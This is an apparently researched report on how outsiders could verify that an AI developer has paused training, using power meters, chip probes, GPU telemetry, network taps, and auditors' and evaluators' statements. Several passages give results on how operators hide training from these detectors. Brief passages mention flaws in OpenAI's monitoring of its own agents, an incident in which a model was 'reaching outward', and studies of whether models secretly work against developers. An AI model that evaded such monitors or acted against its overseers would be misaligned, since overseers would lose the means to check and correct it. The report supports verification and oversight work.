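L is the logarithm of the signal's strength at the chosen frequency, divided by the median strength in that frame. The movement is the path's change in frequency, counted in steps of one-sixteenth of a cycle per second. A path that follows a slowly drifting peak therefore scores well, while one that follows random noise loses points each time it jumps. Sonar operators and astronomers looking for gravitational waves use similar methods to follow faint, drifting signals.

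The researchers set the threshold so that 1% of the simulated inference workloads would cause a false alarm. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the detector found every training run at moderate levels of drift and 96% at the highest level. A simpler test for one fixed frequency found 98% of perfectly steady runs, but only 23% when the pace drifted by 0.4 cycles a second.

The meter has to take at least two readings a second, or about 3.4 if it filters out fast changes first. Each reading must average the power over half a second or less, and a utility's 15-minute interval is 1,800 times that limit. Even with one-second averages, the high and low parts of a typical cycle cancel out and detection falls to 32%.

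### Detection when the operator tries to hide

Kimpson and colleagues also simulated an operator that knew how the detector worked and tried to disguise its training. They tested eight strategies at 46 settings in total. In 43 of those settings, the detector still found at least 95% of training windows (five-minute recordings). The table covers the two disguises that hid the most windows, one of which they added after the first 46 tests.

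| | Windows hidden | Runs caught within 1 hour | Within 6 hours | Within 24 hours | Extra compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most effective disguise | 73% | 44% | 75% | 87% | 93% |
| Next most effective | 55% | 68% | 100% | 100% | 267% |

A day has 288 windows, so a 1% false-alarm rate per window would produce about three false alarms a day at an honest site. The figures for whole runs come from a stricter test that adds up the evidence over time and gave a false alarm in three of 2,000 simulated days without a large training run. Watching for longer than a day would not help much with the last 13% of runs, because in nearly all of them the evidence did not build up.

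The last column shows how much more compute a disguised run needs to reach the same result as an ordinary one. If 5,000 hidden chips trained throughout an 11-day pause, the most effective disguise would make their 55,000 chip-days equivalent to about 28,500 chip-days of ordinary training. But the researchers measured this extra compute on a model with 30 million weights, thousands of times smaller than a frontier model. They also didn't test training that used less than a fifth of the workload's power, and 5,000 chips would be only a twentieth of Example AI's fleet.

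A site that has stopped would pass a day's monitoring about 99.9% of the time, and one using the most effective disguise would pass 13% of the time. The likelihood ratio is about 7.7, so a pass should raise someone's belief in the halt from 50% to 88%. An announcement alone, in the earlier example, raised it only to 54%. The calculation assumes that the simulation is realistic and that the meters cover every site.

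### False alarms and missing rhythms

The detector finds a repeating pattern in the power, which need not come from training. On a real A100, Kimpson and colleagues found that the chip's own power controls made its power draw cycle 0.31 to 0.45 times a second whenever the load varied. Some inference, including bulk evaluation, may also be regular enough to cause an alarm. Example AI increased its evaluation by half during its halt, which could cause such alarms. It would then need to show outsiders the job records for those hours.

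Training that is permitted during a pause causes a similar difficulty. OpenAI continued smaller training runs during its August pause, and the detector might have picked up their rhythm. It can't identify which run produced a rhythm or how large that run is. A fast meter is therefore much more useful for showing a complete halt at a site than a partial one.

This detector would miss some training. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion* gives training steps of up to 10 seconds, which would repeat as slowly as 0.1 cycles a second, below the range the detector searches. Outsiders could extend the range by analyzing longer stretches of data. The method also relies on all the chips working in sync, which they may not do in RL training, the kind that OpenAI paused in August.

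Equipment at the site can remove the rhythm of training from the site's power demand before it reaches the meter. Engineers are designing such equipment because sudden swings in demand are bad for the grid. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026) proposes a power supply that smooths demand in each rack of servers, and *EasyRider* (2026) describes another smoothing system. A developer could install either for legitimate reasons, and the meter would then show a flat reading whether or not the developer was training. Outsiders would need a meter between the smoothing equipment and the chips, which may mean one in every rack.

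The best precaution is to install the meter before the halt, while everyone agrees that training is under way. If the meter records training's regular power fluctuations and they stop at the hour given in the halt statement, their absence afterward is evidence of a pause. Their absence is not evidence if the meter never detected them during training.

Nobody has yet tested the method at a working data center. Kimpson and colleagues say they plan to measure real training on many GPUs, but they don't yet have the equipment. Until the method has been tested, a developer that installed such a meter would be helping to test it as well as making a disclosure.

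### Probes on individual chips

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested a similar idea on a single chip in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. They clamped a current probe around the power cable of an Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces at 10 million readings a second. The chip trained or ran 17 openly available language models, and it also ran 25 workloads unrelated to AI. A classifier then sorted the traces into training, inference and other computing. It was right 97% of the time on models it had not been trained on.

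Training was easiest to recognize by the weight update, when the chip's power briefly dips in a distinctive way. Inference, including evaluation, has neither this update nor the step before it, in which the chip calculates how each weight should change.

Gargiulo and Kulp also recorded 680 traces of disguised training, using four strategies that slowed training by 28% to 69%. They trained the classifier on three strategies at a time and tested it on the fourth. It detected at least 99% of the disguised training in three cases and between 48% and 88% in the hardest case. Adding a rule that detects the dip directly raised the hardest case to at least 98%.

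*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* describes a different method, which needs no examples of training. The outsider records the current while the chip does its declared work, then looks for anything that doesn't match. In a test on one H200 with a small model, the method found all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

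Those recordings are the method's weak point. If the chip is training while the outsider makes them, the monitor can later miss hidden training without any sign that something is wrong. Someone independent therefore has to witness the recordings and should later test the monitor on known training work. An alarm also shows only that the chip did something undeclared, since the monitor reacted as strongly to ordinary scientific computing as to training.

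Both tests used a single GPU, and Example AI has 100,000. The company could fit probes to a random sample, but it would know which chips had them, so finding no training on those chips would be weak evidence about the rest. Probes are more useful when the developer makes a claim about a small, fixed group of chips, such as a cluster it has set aside for inference.

### Satellite images, heat and grid data

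Outsiders can gather some evidence without the developer's help. Satellite photographs show buildings, substations, cooling equipment and generators. They are most useful for checking whether the halt statement lists every large data center, since an unlisted one would be hard to hide from above. They can also reveal gas turbines whose output the developer left out of its electricity records. They can't show who is renting the chips inside a building or what those chips are doing.

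Thermal images come closer to measuring activity, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. But like billing records, they can't distinguish training from inference, since a chip running at 700 watts gives off the same heat doing either. They are also much less precise than billing records. The thermal cameras on the two newest American Landsat satellites have a resolution of about 100 meters, and between them the satellites pass over most places every eight days. Outsiders would get only one or two images during an 11-day pause, if the sky was clear. The images could perhaps confirm that a very large site had shut down for a month, but would probably miss Example AI's 11% fall in power.

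Grid data can help date a sudden stop. When demand falls faster than power stations can respond, the frequency of the alternating current rises across the whole grid. *From Grid to Chip* (2026) describes a 387-megawatt fall in Ireland that pushed the frequency from its normal level of about 50 hertz to 50.341. Anyone can record such an event by plugging a suitable instrument into a wall socket. But a 60-megawatt fall would have a much smaller effect, especially on a larger grid, and a developer that shut its jobs down gradually might cause no visible change. The frequency alone also doesn't show which customer was responsible.

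Grid operators have better instruments closer to the sites. According to Ko and Zhu, monitoring reports have linked AI data centers to oscillations of about one cycle a second. If an operator recorded these oscillations near a developer's site for months, and they stopped on the date the developer says it paused training, the records would support the developer's claim. The operator would have had no reason to collect these records for the developer's benefit, but it might need the site owner's permission to release them.

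## Giving outsiders access to cluster telemetry

Telemetry, the routine readings from chips and the systems around them, can show what each accelerator is doing, whereas an electricity meter records only the total power of a building or rack. Engineers already collect telemetry to find faults, so a developer can offer outsiders access without buying much new equipment. The main weakness is that most readings pass through software the developer controls, so the developer could falsify them.

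### What a cluster already records

Every accelerator has built-in counters. Rahman and Tajdari used nine of them in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*: how busy the chip is, how busy its memory is, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and data sent to and from the host computer. The cluster also keeps job scheduler logs, which the compute account relies on, and its network equipment records how much data passes between machines.

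These records are most useful together. A counter can show that a chip was heavily used, but not whose job it was running. The scheduler's log gives the job's name, but the developer chose that name. If a job labeled "inference" ran on chips whose counters showed a pattern typical of training, outsiders would have reason to ask the developer for an explanation.

Access is more useful if outsiders get the raw readings, because they can then do their own analysis. Nine counters read once a second on 100,000 chips produce about 78 billion readings a day, which would fit on one ordinary hard drive. A summary, such as the share of chips running inference, reveals less to rivals, but outsiders then have to trust whoever calculated it.

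A live feed would reveal a restart within minutes, but it would also let anyone who intercepted it monitor the cluster in real time. Delaying the feed by a day would make it only slightly less useful, even for an 11-day pause. If the developer sends outsiders a cryptographic hash of the readings every hour, it can't secretly edit them during the delay.

Outsiders also don't need readings from every chip, as long as they choose which chips to check, at random and without notice. If 5,000 of 100,000 chips were training in secret, a random sample of 100 would include at least one of them 99.4% of the time.

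Who runs the collector matters most. Rahman and Tajdari distinguish between a company that owns its chips and controls all the software on them, and a cloud tenant, which controls only its own programs. A cloud provider can read the chips' counters without going through its tenant's software. Telemetry may therefore work best for rented capacity, whose electricity records Example AI probably can't release. But a cloud provider that earns billions from the developer, or owns shares in it, is not fully independent.

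### Recognizing training from nine counters

Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200 data-center chip. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. They read the counters once a second, divided the readings into windows, usually of 30 seconds, and calculated 166 features of each window, such as how regularly the power varied. They then classified each window with a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees.

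The version proposed for real use first tests whether the chip is doing AI work and, if it is, then tests whether that work is training or inference. The second test uses patterns over time rather than absolute levels of power and memory use, so it depends less on the particular chip or model.

Outsiders need to see patterns in the telemetry over time, because other work can look like training in a single snapshot. In tests on an H100, 101 of 286 kinds of non-training work had the same ratio of calculation to memory traffic as training.

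The classifier was 98.2% accurate. It correctly identified 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work as training. In a separate test, it was at least 99.4% accurate on each GPU model it was not trained on, so outsiders might be able to prepare a classifier without using the developer's own chips.

The researchers then spent five rounds disguising training and retraining the classifier to catch it. They produced 20 families of disguise, and the classifier caught every one after it had seen examples, but it did worse on unfamiliar disguises. In the last round, the evader could study the classifier's internal workings. The classifier caught 43% of one of that round's two families and 87% of the other. The 43% was the lowest rate for any of the 20 families. The second lowest was 59%, for a much simpler disguise from the first round that kept the chip less busy.

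Training is hard to hide completely because it uses roughly three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text. To train on a piece of text, a chip has to run the model on it and then calculate how each weight should change, and the second step takes about twice as much computation as the first. An operator can spread out this extra work but can't train the model without it.

The classifier is about 88 times as likely to find nothing suspicious in an innocent job as in undisguised training, so that result would raise someone's belief that the job was innocent from 50% to 99%. The ratio is only about 1.7 for the most difficult family of disguises, which would raise that belief from 50% to 63%, assuming that the false-positive rate stayed the same.

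These results come from machines with at most eight GPUs, all made by Nvidia, and the largest model the researchers trained had 70 billion weights. They also did not test inference for many users at once, which many of Example AI's chips do during its halt.

### When the readings can't be trusted

All these figures assume that nobody alters the readings. Rahman and Tajdari say that a monitored company's chips would need a protected path from the counters to the monitoring software, a signature on the readings so that nobody could swap them, and proof that the monitoring software was genuine. Today's GPUs don't offer all of this. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) says that even the H100 has no sealed log of its own use, and that someone with enough control over the host computer can forge its counters.

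A developer that owns its chips might therefore need only some engineering time to falsify its telemetry. Gargiulo and Kulp warn that improving a classifier cannot help it detect such a forgery, because the classifier never receives the real readings.

Forging telemetry is harder when outsiders can also read the facility's power meter, because the developer has to keep the false telemetry consistent with the meter. Rahman and Tajdari ran 49 workloads on a desktop computer plugged into a metered socket, and the power at the wall broadly followed the power that the GPU reported. The computer used 68 to 80 watts beyond what the GPU reported in ordinary AI and scientific work, but 180 to 230 watts when workloads were disguised in ways that made the rest of the computer work unusually hard.

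Monfared and colleagues give the chip a task and time the answer instead of relying on the counters. The answer arrives late if the chip is busy with something else. In one version, the outsider fills most of the chip's memory with random data, then asks at unpredictable moments, up to two minutes apart, for a calculation that needs those data. In a test with 60 gigabytes of data on an H100, the answer took over 350 milliseconds longer if the data were in the host computer's memory instead of on the chip. The chip didn't have room for both the test data and a language model with 72 billion weights, so loading the model caused a detectable delay.

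The method shows whether a chip is in use but not what it is used for, and Monfared and colleagues tested it alongside inference rather than training. It would suit checking a claim that chips are idle. Example AI reported that 30% of its chip-hours were idle or under repair during its halt, and working idle chips have spare memory for the test data. On chips that serve customers, the data would take up memory that the model needs. The researchers did not set a threshold for a suspicious delay or measure error rates, so nobody can yet calculate a likelihood ratio for the test.

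### Why most flags would be false

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when its target is rare. Suppose a cluster runs 10,000 legitimate jobs and 20 hidden training jobs, and the error rates from Rahman and Tajdari apply to whole jobs.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden training jobs | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Innocent jobs | 306 | 9,694 | 10,000 |
| All jobs | 326 | 9,694 | 10,020 |

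About 6% of flagged jobs are training, compared with 0.2% of all jobs. Flags are therefore informative, but most are wrong and someone has to follow up each one. If that took an hour per flag, one person would need about eight weeks. Outsiders could set the classifier to flag only the most suspicious jobs, but they would miss more training.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads inspectors to investigate but doesn't establish a violation. The operator may have made an honest mistake or had a good reason to change its plans. A developer and its outside monitors should agree beforehand on how to respond to an alarm, perhaps by checking the scheduler's log first and then re-running part of the job.

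The 3.06% rate may not hold at a real site. The same paper reports a test of two published classifiers, which use electrical current rather than chip counters, on a chip that was reading prompts. One labeled all of this work as training. The other mislabeled only 2.4% of it but missed a run in which training and inference shared the chip. A developer that moved its chips from training to serving customers might therefore cause many false alarms.

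Outsiders can learn something from the number of flags without investigating them all. In a random sample of 1,000 chips, a 3.06% error rate would produce about 31 flags at an honest site. If 5% of the chips were training in secret, there would be about 78. But an honest site with an 8% error rate would produce about 80. Outsiders therefore need to measure the site's own error rate first, while they watch the chips run inference.

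### RL training looks like inference

The pauses of 2026 mostly concerned RL training, which is harder to recognize from chip readings than pre-training because so much of it is inference. A classifier can therefore correctly label much of an RL run as inference.

The problem is worse if the developer splits its chips into two pools. Suppose 8,000 chips generate answers and 2,000 update the weights. The 8,000 never perform a training calculation, so even a perfect classifier would identify only a fifth of the run's chips. If the cluster has 100,000 chips, a random sample of 100 would miss the training pool 13% of the time. If generating answers also counted as training, the sample would miss the whole run less than 0.01% of the time.

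Nobody knows how well the nine counters would work on RL, because Rahman and Tajdari don't list it among their training runs. Their disguised runs included training mixed with large amounts of inference, which resembles RL in some ways, but the chips in those runs did some training themselves.

Network records and job logs can help distinguish reinforcement learning (RL) from serving customers. During RL, the software has to send the new weights to the chips that generate answers after each update, so large transfers at regular intervals suggest RL. The logs can also show whether the answers went to customers outside the cluster or to the chips that update the weights, where only answers for RL go.

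The usefulness of telemetry also depends on what the developer says it has paused. Telemetry could support a claim that no RL was running at a site. It could provide only much weaker evidence of Anthropic's pause in some RL environments, or of OpenAI's pause on models intended for deployment, because chip counters don't show which tasks a run uses or what the model is for.

### Network taps and sealed evaluation

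*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft from 2026, proposes a way to check a cluster's work without showing outsiders the work itself. The method relies on network taps, devices that copy the data passing through a cable. The draft is about agreements between rival states such as the United States and China, but a developer and an auditor could use a simpler version.

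1. A fiber splitter sends a copy of the cluster's network traffic to the tap.
2. The tap calculates hashes of the traffic and sends only the hashes to the outsiders. The developer keeps the traffic, or a way to reproduce it exactly.
3. The outsiders later pick some of the hashes at random. The developer has to supply the matching traffic to a group of air-gapped computers, meaning computers with no connection to any outside network, inside its own data center.
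4. These computers re-run the work on the model that the developer declared and compare the results.
5. They release only an answer in an agreed format, such as whether the results matched. Each side controls at least one of the computers, and all of them have to agree before anything leaves.

Re-running queries on the fixed model that the developer declared, and comparing the answers with the originals, could detect reinforcement learning (RL) that chip counters miss. RL keeps changing the weights, so answers from a model in training should stop matching those of the declared model, as long as the re-run is precise enough to show the difference.

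To keep its promise, Example AI could use at most 0.4% of its chip-hours for training. The outsiders could check a manageable number of random samples of its declared work, about 750. If they found nothing wrong, they could be 95% confident that less than 0.4% of that work was falsely declared.

Much of the equipment already exists. Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, used 60 devices to copy and time-stamp its network traffic. But according to the draft, no known commercial product calculates the hashes in simple, fixed hardware, which would be easier to inspect and harder to hack. Engineers still have to show that they can split the optical signals at the speeds used inside AI clusters, and find out what other traffic enters and leaves a typical AI data center. The draft's goal, not yet shown in tests, is to install the equipment within weeks or months for less than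 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%.

Training is harder to tap than inference. A group of a few hundred chips can serve customers while exchanging fairly little data with the rest of the data center, so a few taps around the group may be enough. A training run may need a boundary around the whole cluster, or taps on the much faster connections inside it. In the comments, the author suggests starting with inference and auditing finished models until checks on training are ready. That order suits a halt, when the developer claims to be running only inference and evaluation.

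*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates which methods engineers could implement securely with a year's preparation. Some of these methods restrict what a cluster can do instead of just observing it.

| Method | Purpose | Ready within a year? |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the fast connections between racks | Slow down training across many racks | Yes |
| Limit the data rate | Allow text through but little else | Yes |
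| Re-run outputs | Check that they came from the declared model | Probably |
| Wipe memory regularly | Erase any undeclared model | Perhaps impractical |
| Proof of work or memory | Check that declared inference uses nearly all the capacity | Probably, but nobody has demonstrated a robust version |

These are one person's judgments after about a week's research. The author first called it an open question whether anyone could introduce effective checks quickly. After more discussion, the author added that this was probably feasible and that some prototypes were likely within a few months.

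A commenter on the network-tap draft argued that exact re-runs would force developers to freeze or rebuild much of their software, which would slow honest work too. The author replied that common inference programs already give identical results under fixed conditions. The commenter accepted this for inference but not for training, and added that frequent false alarms could lead users to dismiss real ones. The draft leaves open how to tell a technical fault from cheating.

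### The developer's objections

**Trade secrets.** Anthropic has redacted evidence from METR's work to keep it from competitors, and cluster telemetry could be sensitive for the same reason. Rahman and Tajdari reply that their counters give no access to a model's weights, training data or training settings, but the counters can still reveal something about the model. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes an AI-based inspector, built by Hausenloy and Li, that used similar readings to classify a model's size and to tell training from inference.

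Faster or more detailed signals can reveal much more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that used signals leaking from hardware to recover a model's design and weights, and others that reconstructed users' text. A developer therefore has good reason to refuse outsiders a raw, high-speed feed, but less reason to refuse once-a-second readings to an auditor who is bound by a confidentiality agreement and publishes only a conclusion.

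Chip counters don't contain customers' prompts or answers. Scheduler logs may contain customers' names, but the developer can replace them with codes. Network taps are more intrusive because they copy everything that passes through the cable. Sharing only hashes of this traffic keeps its contents from outsiders, but the developer may have to store the traffic itself until outsiders can no longer ask for it. That could conflict with a promise to delete customers' data quickly. The developer could shorten the period for such requests, but this would also give outsiders less time to re-examine old records with better tools.

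A new connection to a training cluster gives attackers another possible way in. This security objection is especially strong at OpenAI, which took its frontier training offline after the September incident and would have to make an exception for a live telemetry feed.

The draft proposes one-way optical links to address this, so that nobody can send commands back through the connection that carries the results out. This doesn't fully answer OpenAI's concern, since the model in that incident was reaching outward. Under the draft, the developer's own equipment also receives and resends each outgoing message, which removes anything hidden in the timing or the light signal. The outsiders' device checks that the content hasn't changed.

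A delayed daily summary in a fixed format would carry less risk than a live feed, and the developer could inspect it before sending it. An evaluator with staff-like access could read the telemetry on site, without an outside connection.

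## Commissioning a statement from an auditor or evaluator

Example AI would probably not publish its job logs or raw telemetry, but it could show them to an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement. The auditor would then publish a conclusion. Readers wouldn't see the evidence, so they would need to know how much checking the auditor's wording implies.

### Three kinds of statement

Accountants report on many claims besides company accounts, such as a factory's reported carbon emissions. International standards provide for three main kinds of report, and American standards have close equivalents.

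In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the developer and the auditor agree on a list of tests. The auditor performs them and reports the findings, but gives no opinion on whether the developer's claim is true or whether the tests were enough to show it.

The other two kinds are assurance engagements, in which the auditor examines the claim against stated criteria, decides what to test and signs a conclusion. For limited assurance, auditors mostly ask questions and check that the figures are consistent, then report whether anything they saw suggests the claim is wrong. Reasonable assurance takes much more work. The auditor considers how the claim could be false, collects evidence on each possibility, and states outright whether the claim is correct in all important respects. Auditors normally provide this level of assurance on company accounts. The standards describe it as high but short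 of certainty, and give no percentage.

An auditor might write these sentences about Example AI's halt:

| Kind of report | Sentence for the 30 days from May 3, 2027 |
|---|---|
| Agreed-upon procedures | "We searched the job log that Example AI gave us for its Ohio data center and found no job labeled as pre-training or reinforcement learning." |
| Limited assurance | "Based on our work, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that Example AI's halt statement contains a material error." |
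| Reasonable assurance | "In our opinion, Example AI's halt statement is accurate in all material respects." |

The sentence about the job log could be true even if Example AI had trained at full speed all month. The company could have run the training in Texas or on rented chips, labeled it "evaluation", or deleted the entries before handing over the log. The assurance sentences cover the whole halt statement, including every site and the limit on other training. If the company had trained in Texas, the reasonable assurance opinion would be wrong, and the auditor would have to explain how it missed the run.

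An agreed-upon procedures report is therefore only as useful as the tests it covers. Example AI could make the report much more useful by letting its rivals choose the tests. They might ask the auditor to count the chips at every site, compare the job logs with the utility's readings, and re-run 59 randomly chosen pieces of work. They should also ask whether the auditor is independent, because American standards generally require independence for agreed-upon procedures but the international standard does not.

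Assurance standards require criteria clear enough for different auditors to reach similar conclusions. No accounting body appears to have published such criteria for a halt in AI training, so the developer would have to supply them in its statement. The auditor could use Example AI's weekly limit on other training as a threshold for deciding which errors matter. But the company's residual of unexplained chip-hours could hide much more training than that limit allows. Unless Example AI explained more of those chip-hours, the auditor would have to qualify its opinion or decline to give one.

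All three kinds of report can describe either a single date or a period. SOC 2 reports, which many cloud companies use to reassure customers about security, come in both forms. A Type 1 report covers how a company has designed its safeguards as of one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often between three months and a year. A report on a single date is almost no evidence of a halt. If the auditor were due at noon, Example AI could save its models' weights at 11:00, stop the jobs, and restart them at 13:00, losing about two hours' work.

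An auditor's statement can cover the whole period of a pause only if someone preserves evidence from the pause's first hour. Negotiating a contract with an auditor could easily take longer than OpenAI's 11-day pause in September, so a developer that expects to pause should hire the auditor beforehand.

### Proof of reserves

The public readily mistakes a narrow statement for a broad one, as cryptocurrency exchanges have shown. FTX, one of the largest exchanges, collapsed in November 2022 after using its customers' deposits. Other exchanges then hurried to publish "proof of reserves" reports, which were supposed to show that they still held their customers' assets.

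In December 2022, the accounting firm Mazars published an agreed-upon procedures report on the bitcoin holdings of Binance, the largest crypto exchange, as of the end of November 22. Mazars found that the holdings covered 97% of what Binance owed its customers in bitcoin, or 101% after an adjustment for loans, and it gave no opinion. Customers wanted to know whether Binance could repay everyone, in every currency, on any day. The report didn't address that, but the percentages and the accounting firm's name could still reassure them. About a week later, Mazars stopped doing such work for crypto companies, citing concern about how the public understood the reports.

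In March 2023, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States, warned investors that proof of reserves reports are not audits and provide no meaningful assurance. A crypto exchange could borrow assets for the day of the test or lend them out the day after. The report might also leave out some of what the exchange owed, and then even an accurate count of its assets would not show that it was solvent.

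A developer could exploit a narrow report by stopping its jobs only for the day of the test or by leaving a rented cluster off its list of sites, much as a cryptocurrency exchange could borrow coins or leave out a debt. If the developer commissions agreed-upon procedures, its announcement should quote the auditor's sentence in full instead of describing the halt as "independently verified". The contract could also allow the auditor to correct the developer in public.

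### Who can redact, and who can block

Most of the outsiders now working inside AI companies are specialist evaluators rather than accountants, and they don't use accountants' standard wording. Their statements' usefulness depends partly on what the company lets them see and publish.

**OpenAI's pilot.** METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI from July 21 to August 11, 2026. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they could examine internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had them accompanied on site, and their OpenAI-issued devices stayed in the building. The researchers found several weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions.

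OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions, so a reader of such a summary can't tell whether anything important is missing.

OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes when they published their summary on October 22. The review covered the monitoring system as it stood on July 21 and earlier, so it supports OpenAI's claim that the flaws existed but not that it fixed them. An agreed-upon procedures report would be well suited to checking the fixes, because an evaluator could repeat each attack and report whether it still worked.

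The review also shows that what evaluators report on depends on what the developer asks them to examine. If OpenAI's two-week pause in RL training that summer was continuous, outside researchers were at OpenAI for at least several days of it. But they were there to test the monitoring system, and their findings don't address whether RL training had stopped.

On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff can share information with them as they would with colleagues, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

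Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks those redactions were justified. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of access. The middle tier gets less access but similar publication rights, while evaluators in the lowest tier, which includes the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, do limited reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

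These terms were negotiated. Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what reviewers published, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic later became more open, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and disclose limits on access.

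In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". On November 16, the company announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, which study how AI models behave. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces many of the terms and welcomes the choice of assessors, but argues that the access falls short of Altman's promise.

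Apollo will have six people work inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developer and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and plans a second test of its monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended. Goodfire will analyze models' internals during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

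OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even if it is the evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can confirm it some other way. Suppose an engineer told Apollo that a supposedly paused run had never stopped. If Apollo couldn't find the run in the records and OpenAI declined to attest to the engineer's account, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions. An attentive reader might learn something from that, but much less than from the engineer's account.

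According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

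| Arrangement | What the developer can redact | What the evaluator can say about redactions |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | Sensitive information | Nothing independently |
| METR's study of Anthropic's pace, August to October | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic made any, and whether findings depended on them |
| METR embedded at Anthropic, announced in October | Information in narrow, predefined categories | Whether they were justified |
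| Apollo at OpenAI, announced in November | Confidential information, including evidence | How they affect its conclusions |

None of these arrangements appears to include checking whether training has paused, though METR's work on OpenAI's largest RL run comes close. METR will be able to sample checkpoints and training records from that run. If these are reliably dated, a two-week gap in them would support a claim that the run had paused for two weeks. Other runs at OpenAI could have continued during that time, and METR would need access to the whole company's compute records to rule that out.

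### What METR concluded about Anthropic's pace

METR's study of Anthropic, published on November 5, is the closest precedent for an outside statement about a developer's training. From August 12 to October 29, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The study began before the embedded program and was separate from it.

METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from pre-training and RL, and figures for training compute in many areas. It also conducted about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic withheld relevant information in a small number of cases, according to the passages of METR's report that Mowshowitz reproduces in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

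METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. Part of the evidence was an index combining scores from many benchmarks, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

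METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's estimate as about 80%, with a lot of uncertainty. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as productive. The employees had answered with little effort, and individual gains may not carry over to the whole company. METR also warned that its index could exaggerate progress because it measures tasks whose results are easy to check.

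METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic was allowed to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions freely, according to the German translation of its report in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgment more than was ideal, especially because researchers at both organizations were unsure how to interpret some of the redacted evidence.

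Redaction should weaken a conclusion about a halt less than it weakens an estimate like METR's. METR had to combine many ambiguous measurements to estimate speed, and another expert with the same data might have reached a different figure. The question of whether 36 million chip-hours went to training or to other uses leaves less room for interpretation. The evaluator could publish its tests, the number of failures, the residual and any access the developer refused, and leave out the rest of the compute account.

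METR started work on August 12, so it was probably at Anthropic for part of the RL pause that the company reported on August 31. It might have received figures showing a drop in RL training. But METR's study was about the speed of research, and Anthropic's claim that it paused RL training still rests on the company's word.

### Why unwelcome findings matter

An evaluator's endorsement is informative only if the evaluator is less likely to endorse a false halt than a real one. Suppose, for illustration, that an evaluator endorses 95% of real halts and 20% of false ones. Its endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 4.75 and should raise a reader's belief in the halt from 50% to 83%. If the evaluator endorsed every claimed halt, the ratio would be 1 and the reader should ignore the endorsement.

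Readers can't observe how often an evaluator approves false claims, but they can see whether it has ever published anything its host would rather have kept quiet. In May 2026, for example, METR reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed very little catastrophic risk from automating research. In its original review, METR (2026) wrote that it did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion". Five months later Anthropic gave METR more access than any other evaluator, so the criticism evidently didn't end the relationship.

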